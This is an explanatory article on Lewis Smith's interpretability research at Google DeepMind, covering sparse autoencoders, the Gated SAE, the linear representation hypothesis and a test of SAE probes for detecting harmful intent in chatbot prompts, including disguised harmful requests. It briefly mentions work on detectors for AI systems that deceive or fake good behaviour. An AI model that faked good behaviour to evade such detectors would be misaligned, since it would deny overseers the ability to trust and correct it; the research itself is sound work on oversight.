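# Lewis Smith on the limits of sparse autoencoders and the linear representation hypothesis

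## Sparse autoencoders and Smith's part in building them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal components. Lewis Smith, who helped build SAEs at Google DeepMind, later argued that the field was expecting too much of them.

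Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and earlier published on uncertainty in neural networks, according to the index ML Anthology. Five works matter here. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, April 2024), a technical paper with Smith as third of eight authors, proposed a better way to train SAEs. In August 2024 Smith published an essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, noting that its views were personal and not the team's. A joint team report, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025), described a test in which a simpler method outperformed SAEs and announced that the team would give SAE research a lower priority. The other two works concern tools for catching AI systems that deceive. They are *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception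 Detector*, a post by Smith and Eleni Angelou from February 2025, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda from November 2025. That paper was still the newest entry on Smith's own list of posts in May 2026. Smith is also an author of the team's two late-2025 posts on "pragmatic" interpretability, but not of the five June 2026 posts in the team's series *GDM Interp Progress Updates*.

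### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

Real networks mostly lack the convenient arrangement of one entry per concept, where one number rises when the text is in Arabic and another rises when the subject of the sentence is plural. A single neuron tends to fire in unrelated contexts, which researchers call polysemanticity, so they look at directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers across the whole list. To measure how far an activation points along it, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

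The easiest way to find a useful direction is with a linear probe. Someone collects activations from texts with and without a certain property, then fits a direction **w** and an offset *b* so that the score **w**·**x** + *b* is positive for the first group and negative for the second. Probes are simple to train and run, but a person has to decide beforehand what to look for and supply the labels.

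A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but a language model with a few thousand dimensions plausibly represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues state it, a model encodes many more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a fixed direction, and the overlap between directions is tolerable because only a few concepts are active on any one input.

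For example, a two-dimensional plane can represent three concepts as arrows at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the activation reads −0.5 along each of the other two arrows, and a rule that ignores negative readings removes the error completely. If the first two concepts are both active at that strength, each lowers the other's reading, so both read 0.5 instead of 1. Overlap therefore causes little error when few concepts are active and more when many are. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, so the errors are smaller.

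Superposition is a claim about how many directions a network can use. It depends on a more basic claim, the linear representation hypothesis, whose usual wording Smith's essay quotes as "networks represent features of the input as directions in representation space". A feature here is a property or concept that a network might represent. Smith calls the direction itself an "atom", a word that doesn't assume the direction stands for anything a person would recognise. The usual wording doesn't specify whether the hypothesis covers some features or all of them, and much of Smith's later criticism depends on this ambiguity.

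### From activation to latents and back

If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and the task is to recover the set. An SAE attempts this without labels. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation **x** with *n* entries and computes a much longer list **f**(**x**) with *M* entries, almost all of them zero:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

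ReLU, the rule from the example above, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the *M* units is a latent, with its own direction and, on each input, its own activation strength. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which Smith co-wrote, uses the word "latent" to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the concepts that the language model is supposed to contain. Earlier papers, including the Gated SAE paper, used "feature" for what the SAE had learned. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* have between about 16,000 and about a million latents each.

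The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all these weights over millions or billions of activations so as to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

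The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy activations through thousands of latents at once, and researchers would learn nothing from it. If λ is too high, the SAE reconstructs activations badly. Researchers then look at the texts on which each latent fires most strongly and try to say what those texts have in common.

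Latents often matched recognizable concepts, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. The theory had predicted something like this before anyone looked for it, and Smith, in the comments under *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, called the sequence "genuinely quite great science". The results encouraged hopes of a full catalogue. If a larger SAE finds more concepts, a large enough one might find all of them, and people could then check a model for danger by reading the list. Smith recounts in the essay that Anthropic's interpretability team had trained an SAE with 34 million latents and speculated that orders of magnitude more features remained to be found.

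Researchers can't check an SAE as they would an image classifier, by comparing its output with human labels, because they don't know which concepts the model really used and need the SAE to find them. Smith and colleagues gave this lack of ground truth as their reason for testing SAEs on a practical task, and added that it was unclear whether such "true concepts" exist at all. Smith had written in the comments that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to imply that a sufficiently wide or well-tuned SAE should converge on one true set of features, perhaps with a visible jump in the results as researchers compare SAEs trained with different sizes and settings. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

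So researchers have relied on substitutes. One is L0, the average number of active latents per input. Another is "loss recovered", which measures how much worse the language model predicts text when its activation is replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. On this scale, 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros. Researchers also ask human raters whether latents make sense. L0 and loss recovered measure how compactly and faithfully an SAE rebuilds activations, but an SAE could do well on both with directions that the model doesn't use.

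### The Gated SAE

The Gated SAE paper set out to improve the trade-off between those two measures, starting from a flaw in the penalty. Researchers want few latents to be active, but the usual training methods can't directly penalise the number of active latents, because that number changes in jumps and those methods need a penalty that changes smoothly. The standard recipe therefore penalises the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' strengths, instead.

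The problem appears even with a single latent. Suppose its direction is already correct and its true strength on some input is *x* = 3. Training picks the estimate *f* that minimises (*x* − *f*)² + λ*f*, with λ = 1. The correct estimate, *f* = 3, has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 3, for a total of 3. Lowering the estimate to 2.5 adds 0.25 in error but reduces the penalty by 0.5, for a total of 2.75. This is the minimum, because the slope −2(3 − *f*) + 1 is zero at *f* = 2.5.

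In general, the best estimate is *x* − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, latents whose true strength is below 0.5 go silent, which is the purpose of the penalty. Every other latent is also underestimated by 0.5, with no benefit. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Raising λ to get more sparsity makes it worse, and at λ = 2 the underestimate is 1.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced the problem to the encoder's having two jobs. It decides which latents are active, and it estimates how active they are. Only the first job needs a penalty. The Gated SAE gives each job its own path:

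$$\tilde{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}[\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}) > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{mag}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{mag}})$$

$$\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{gate}}$$

The bracketed term is the gate, which equals 1 where its input is positive and 0 elsewhere. The ReLU term gives the magnitude, and the circled dot multiplies the two for each latent. In the example, the penalty may still push the gate's input from 3 down to 2.5, but the gate stays open because the input is still positive. The penalty doesn't apply to the magnitude term, which can still be 3.

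Two full encoders would increase the SAE's parameter count by half, so the encoders share their directions and differ only in a scale and an offset for each latent. This makes them equivalent to one ordinary encoder with a threshold, which sets anything below the threshold to zero and passes anything above it through at full strength.

Training the gate takes some care, because a step from 0 to 1 has no slope. The reconstruction error cannot tell the gate which latents to keep, and a penalty on its own would simply push every gate shut. The loss therefore has three terms:

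$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{x}))\|^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x}))\|_1 + \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{gate}}(\mathbf{x})))\|^2$$

The last one, the auxiliary loss, penalizes poor reconstruction from the gate's own positive values. This encourages the gate to stay open for latents that help rebuild the activation. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values don't distort the real decoder. Performance fell when the team unfroze the copy.

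The team compared Gated and standard SAEs on the one-layer model GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B. Because a training step for a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. Across typical settings, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity, and the shrinkage disappeared. They outperformed the standard SAEs at every site tested in Pythia, and at all but one of the Gemma sites in two of the three kinds of location.

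Correcting shrinkage accounts for only part of the Gated SAE's improvement. The team also took a trained standard SAE, froze its directions and trained it only to rescale and shift its activation strengths. This removed the underestimates but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE, which suggests that the old penalty had also made the directions worse.

It is less clear whether the new latents were easier to understand. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from scored it from 0 to 2, as uninterpretable, "maybe" or interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that gated latents were at least comparable in interpretability.

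According to the paper, discussions with Smith about shrinkage inspired Rajamanoharan's design. Smith also helped with the code and wrote an appendix that separates two things an SAE does at once, learning a dictionary of directions and choosing which of them to use on a given input. Smith kept the trained dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a stronger search algorithm. Gated dictionaries were slightly better than standard ones. More surprisingly, training for the desired sparsity did not reliably give the best dictionary for it. Dictionaries trained with around 100 active latents often beat sparser ones even when the search could use only 10.

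The appendix also notes that a language model has no such search algorithm inside it, so the model may be unable to use directions that only a long search can recover. Some researchers took this as a reason to trust the SAE's crude encoder, but the appendix does not settle the question. The paper's limitations section adds that SAEs assume sparsity and linearity, and that people may draw wrong conclusions from them if those assumptions are false.

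The Gated SAE was soon surpassed. In July 2024, in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), working without Smith, kept the threshold, dropped the separate gate and found a way to penalise the number of active latents directly. Their design gave more faithful reconstructions at equal sparsity. The following month, *Gemma Scope* used it for an open release of more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents in total, on the Gemma 2 models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the collection to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It covers every layer of these models with both SAEs and transcoders, a related tool that imitates what a layer does to its input.

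## Are all of a network's features linear directions?

Smith split the linear representation hypothesis (LRH) into two forms in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* because it was ambiguous. The weak LRH is that "some or many features used by neural networks are represented as atoms", and the strong LRH is that "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported. He thought the strong form was much more speculative, because finding many linear features is poor evidence about the features nobody has found.

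Because of the words in brackets, a single feature that isn't a direction wouldn't refute Smith's strong form. Refuting a claim about the vast majority of features would require counting them, and researchers don't agree on what to count. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), kept Smith's allowance for exceptions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shortened the strong form to "All features", which a single counterexample would refute. Braun called the strong claim "almost certainly false", but that version of the claim had requirements that Smith's doesn't. Directions also had to keep their meaning across contexts, scale smoothly and be independent of each other.

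Smith also separated the LRH from monosemanticity, the assumption that each atom stands for something a person can understand in isolation. If a network computed only with atoms, but many of them matched no human concept, the strong LRH would be true and monosemanticity false. If every variable had a clear meaning but took a more complicated form than a direction, such as a position on a curve, the variables would be monosemantic and the LRH false.

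Smith's "strong feature hypothesis" joins the two. If both held, a long enough list of labelled features would describe the whole computation. Smith wasn't sure that many researchers would defend this hypothesis when stated explicitly, but thought that some held it and that common practice depended on it. For example, researchers often rank latents by how easily a person can label them from the texts that activate them. This makes sense only if atoms have meanings that people can label in this way, which neither the LRH nor superposition implies.

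### Simple concepts and long catalogues

Much of Smith's case is against monosemanticity. If each atom has one simple meaning, there should be some way to decide which meanings are simple. It isn't clear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, or whether "dog" or "greyhound" is simpler if a network has atoms for both. Smith accepted that one atom can be more monosemantic than a particular neuron, and that a model might well give "dog" its own atom, but doubted that the world comes already divided into simple concepts that a network must find. This is an objection to monosemanticity as a standard, and it leaves open what networks contain.

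The example of a loop counter is a bigger problem for the usual methods. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions. The counter's role is simple, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, researchers who looked only at the texts that activated it would probably see no pattern and mark it uninterpretable. Smith mentioned one near-exception, a feature for the "nth item in a list", but counted it as a feature of the input because the list is in the text. Smith did not identify a loop counter in an actual language model, but argued that there is no reason for such variables to be absent unless a single pass through the layers can do only shallow computation.

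Smith also argued that a latent's meaning depends on its use, and supported this with an observation from real models. In small Pythia models, Smith examined the circuit (the group of components that together do a task) for handling relative clauses and found latents that seemed to mark a noun as singular or plural. Many of these latents appeared to have a narrower meaning on the texts where they fired most strongly, so a label based on those texts would have missed their role in the circuit. Smith gave no figures, so this is an illustration more than a result.

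An SAE with more latents can also give a worse catalogue of a model's features. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three atoms for colour (red, blue and green) and three for shape (circle, triangle and square). All six are at right angles to one another, and each has strength 1 when present. The activation for a red circle is then the red atom plus the circle atom. An SAE with six latents can reconstruct every object using two active latents. An SAE with nine latents can instead use one latent for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active per object.

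The sparsity penalty favours the SAE that memorises the nine combinations. If the penalty counts active latents, it falls by half, from 2λ to λ. If it adds up their strengths, it falls by less. The arrow for a red circle has length √2, so its single latent fires at about 1.41, while the two separate latents add up to 2. Apart from shrinkage, both SAEs rebuild the activations perfectly. All nine labels would be accurate, but someone reading them could still fail to notice that the model treats colour and shape separately.

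In the extreme case, which Smith credits to Leo Gao of OpenAI, a wide enough SAE could learn one latent for every example in its training data. But memorising takes many latents. With 100 colours and 100 shapes there are 10,000 combinations and only 200 true atoms, so training should push an SAE with a few hundred latents towards learning the atoms. Smith's worry therefore applies most to SAEs with more latents than they need to represent the atoms.

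### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known evidence against the strong LRH came from SAEs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They excluded any feature that a change of axes would split into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own axis.

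A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two latents at once for every point on a circle, so the SAE tends to learn many latents with similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting clouds of points. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. All three GPT-2 circles were in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on an automatic score of how hard a feature is to split.

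To see why one direction isn't enough, number the days from 0 to 6, starting with Monday, and place day *d* at

$$(\cos\theta_d,\ \sin\theta_d), \qquad \theta_d = \frac{2\pi d}{7}$$

Tuesday and Sunday both have a horizontal coordinate of about 0.62, so a model that used only that axis couldn't distinguish them. With both coordinates, it could add two days by rotating the point two sevenths of the way around the circle.

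Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. In both models, the team moved the activation to another day's or month's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have the circles and still do the arithmetic badly.

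In reply to a comment on the essay, Smith said the work showed that a model of one-dimensional features is at least incomplete. One way to keep the hypothesis is to define "linear" more broadly. The circle lies in a flat plane within the activation space, and Engels and colleagues agree that it is linear in that sense, though not one-dimensional. Smith thought most of the essay's arguments would still hold under a broader definition like this, but warned that people can defend the hypothesis against almost any finding by making "feature" vaguer.

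A reply that concedes less is that each day is still linearly separable. The seven days sit at the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other six. If a probe points at Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday alone. The model may therefore have seven ordinary atoms that happen to lie in the same plane.

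A successful probe can't settle this. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where an activation is a sum of fixed directions multiplied by the features' values, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover those values. They proved that accessibility requires more dimensions. If at most *k* features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to *k* when any decoding method is allowed, but roughly with *k*² when the readout must be linear. The probe for Tuesday shows that a simple readout can detect the day, which is compatible with either seven atoms or one two-dimensional feature.

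The two descriptions differ in how they treat points between days. If the circle is a single continuous feature, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should mean something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In Mistral 7B, the words "very early on" shifted a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps between the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days, moved an activation around it at constant speed in an early layer, and measured the effect on the output. The output barely changed near each day's average and changed quickly between the averages.

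They also looked for something that might occupy the gaps between days on the ring. In Llama, neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but clock times moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3°. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the time the model predicted, such as a train's departure, by about a minute at most, while a push of the same size off the ring changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation mostly moved from one of them towards the centre of the circle, not around the ring to the other.

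This makes seven separate states more plausible than a continuous ring, which weakens the circle as a counterexample to the strong LRH but doesn't rule it out. The days still lie in calendar order, and Gupta and colleagues don't regard that geometry as meaningless. They note that the weekday names in the model's vocabulary account for part of the staircase, and that weekdays are discrete to begin with. Colours, which vary continuously, might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented cyclic concepts as circles but didn't use the circles for the computation.

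### What would refute the hypothesis?

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In their survey, published in September 2026, they adopt Smith's two forms of the hypothesis and list several counterexamples to the strong one. Besides the circles, these include spirals that represent numbers and, in a recurrent network, an "onion" of concentric shells that represents a token's position. The onion is arguably a harder case than the circle, because the length of the activation carries information that its direction doesn't. But that network has an older design than current language models do.

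They mainly object that the weak form covers only "some" features, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of them. Smith conceded something similar in a later comment. He said the evidence clearly shows that researchers can often find linear directions, but that the claim about "some or many features" may have gone somewhat beyond that evidence.

Lee and colleagues propose claiming linearity for one feature at a time, in a named model, layer and dataset. Researchers would first check whether a linear readout recovers the feature within a set margin of error, and then whether changing the representation changes the model's output accordingly. The result can depend on which feature is tested. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece"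 reached 99%.

The proposal makes the LRH testable, but it no longer addresses Smith's question, which was about a network's features as a whole. It also doesn't fully settle the case of the weekdays. If the seven days are points on a circle, a linear readout that scores each day and picks the highest can identify every day correctly. By this measure the days are linearly represented, although the survey lists them as a counterexample.

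### The atomic theory

The best evidence for the strong LRH is recent. In 2024, Smith knew of no evidence that wide SAEs converge, as the strong LRH seems to predict. Other results looked even worse for the hypothesis. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different latents, and broad latents in small SAEs often split into narrower ones in larger SAEs.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, took the strong form as a postulate, without exceptions, and worked out what should follow:

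$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the activation for a text *x*, the *a*ᵢ are the directions of *M* atoms, and the *z*ᵢ are their strengths, at most *K* of which are above zero for any text. The directions must also differ enough for the activation to determine which atoms are active.

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that reconstructs every activation exactly. If the inputs are varied enough, the other dictionary needs at least *K* active atoms, and if it has fewer than *M* atoms in total, it must sometimes use at least 2*K* at once. If it matches both numbers, it is the same dictionary with its atoms in a different order. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person then needs a second word, "nosidewalk",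 so the combined word saves nothing.

The theorem doesn't apply to Smith's example, so the nine memorised combinations of colour and shape don't contradict it. They need only one active latent, while the true dictionary has *K* = 2. The theorem requires inputs that meet a condition Peng and colleagues call richness. For every set of *K* atoms, there must be inputs that combine them, at strengths varied enough not to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. Smith's example doesn't meet this condition because no object combines the atoms for red and blue, and because the strengths are fixed at 1, which puts all red circles at a single point. The example isn't unusual, since many everyday properties exclude each other, as the days of the week do.

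The tests rest on a different result, the "recovery principle". If an SAE is allowed the right number of active latents, and no atom occurs only when some other atom does, then larger SAEs should recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an SAE must be four times as large to double the number of atoms that the proof guarantees it will recover. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guaranteed number.

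Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. When the team compared activation strengths instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

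They also found that a latent for words beginning with "a" split as the SAEs grew but reappeared in the largest ones. When the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the splitting disappeared. This suggests that much of the trouble Smith described comes from too strict a limit on active latents, which researchers can relax, rather than from the absence of true atoms.

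This result supports a prediction that had seemed to fail, but it's weaker evidence for the strong LRH than for the weak one. Even if only the most common features were linear, SAEs of every size would probably find them, so the same directions would still persist. The threshold for a match was also generous, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to differ by about 45°. Both models were text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. Peng and colleagues suggest studying the activations inside other language models next.

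Ordinary atoms with correlated strengths can produce curved shapes, including circles, and small sets of latents reproduced such shapes for dates and colours. So a curve in the activations doesn't by itself refute the atomic theory, although describing the curve directly may still be simpler.

By then Smith had become more confident that the strong feature hypothesis was false. At the end of 2025, the essay became eligible for the forum LessWrong's review of older posts. In a review of it, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title, mainly because of a regress argument against versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. Smith found another version "more defensible and interesting", though still doubtful. It holds that atoms are the main format in which a model works but leaves open what they mean. The theory of Peng and colleagues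 is of this kind, since none of its theorems requires that a person could say what an atom stands for.

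## Do sparse autoencoders find the concepts people need?

Even if an SAE correctly recovers a model's atoms, it may be little help to someone looking for a particular concept, because the atoms may not match the concepts people care about. The March 2025 update, with Smith and Senthooran Rajamanoharan as joint first authors, tested SAEs on one such concept, harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs will ever help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model is faking good behaviour, they should already be able to do something that simpler methods can't. The team wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability too, and seemed likely to favour SAEs. They would have been encouraged even if SAEs had come a close second.

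The team chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chatbot, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe can use every direction in the activation, so it may learn cues that just happen to separate the training examples. A sparse probe can use only a few latents. If those latents stand for real concepts, such as danger or violence, it should pick up fewer such cues. The team therefore expected SAEs to have no advantage on familiar data but thought they might do better on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

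### The harmful-intent test

The team used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have complied.

To make the task harder, the team disguised some of the harmful requests and wrote harmless look-alikes, which quote a harmful text but ask only for an innocent operation on its wording. The training data contained four kinds of disguise and two kinds of look-alike. Two more kinds of disguise and two more kinds of look-alike appeared only in the OOD test, which also took its prompts from different collections. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

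The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. If a probe rates three harmful prompts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it rates the harmful prompt higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.89.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on the validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD test. SAE probes could hardly have beaten it, but they could have matched it. Probes that used a single latent were clearly worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Sparse probes with more latents did almost perfectly on familiar data but worse on the OOD test, the opposite of what the team had predicted for good SAEs.

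In the update, sparse probes could fit the training set with about 20 latents. With five or more, they came close to the linear probe's score, though a small gap usually remained.

The SAEs were trained on general text rather than the model's own conversations, so the team suspected the SAEs lacked latents for chat-specific concepts. Finetuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch gave similar results.

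The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar data, these probes scored less than 0.003 below probes trained on the original activations. On the OOD test, they scored 0.048 below, or 0.039 after finetuning. The SAEs had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts, which was a handicap in addition to using few latents.

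SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its dataset. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The final scores therefore understate what SAEs contributed, although the team thought it could plausibly have found the flaw by other means.

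### Why the sparse probes fell short

Smith and colleagues suggested four explanations and guessed that a mixture of them was at work:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.
- The SAEs may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly.
- The SAEs may lack some of the necessary directions altogether.
- The SAEs may represent accidental cues just as well as relevant concepts, which would give a sparse probe no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

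If harmful intent isn't a simple combination of latents, a sparse probe could fail even on a perfect SAE. This is the only possibility that would count against SAEs in principle. The team added that the concept might just be vague, because it depends on the labeller's values, but then it's surprising that linear probes generalised so well. Better training might fix unclean or missing latents. A person could remove latents for accidental cues by hand, though the team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data.

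A commenter on the update objected that the model's concept may differ from the labellers'. Suppose the model represents "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the labellers define it. An SAE that finds schmarmful intent has correctly identified the model's concept, but a probe built on it will make mistakes where the two concepts differ. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. The model's concept should be more useful for that than the labellers'.

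There is some evidence that the information a probe detects can differ from the information a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and layer using a probe for whether a statement is true. They ranked SAE latents by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. Removing 16 latents that ranked high in both rankings changed the model's answer to 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only in the probe ranking and 1% for random latents. The linear probe's success on harmful intent therefore doesn't show that Gemma itself uses the labellers' concept.

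This objection defends SAEs better as descriptions of a model than as practical tools. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the update, replied in the comments that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a slightly lower score, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the SAEs were bad.

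### The decision to deprioritise SAEs

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and that SAEs would "remain a tool in our toolkit". It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it didn't call them useless or say that everyone should stop working on them. It advised researchers to spend less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which the Gated SAE was designed to improve, and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

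The harmful-intent result was "not enough to pivot on" by itself, and the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. Nanda said he changed his mind because several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had shown many technical flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. The update also cites parallel studies, including one by Farrell and colleagues, who found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Wu and colleagues found the same for steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept.

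*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was the largest probing study. It covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored both this paper and the update, so the two aren't fully independent.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help a researcher. For each dataset, they simulated a researcher who picks the method that does best on validation data and then applies it to new test data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team then tried very small training sets, uneven classes and wrong labels, where restricting the probe to meaningful latents should help most. On average, SAE probes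 gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

Sparse autoencoders also did worse than linear probes when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation.

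### Stronger baselines

Several apparent advantages of SAEs shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the methods they compared SAEs with. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token, and their SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when they copied the Anthropic approach, then fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from different tokens.

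Similarly, one SAE latent flagged as ungrammatical some sentences that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. An ordinary linear probe exposed the same problem, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that SAEs had made such flaws much easier to find in practice. They also thought the simpler method might miss an accidental cue that was only the second or third most important.

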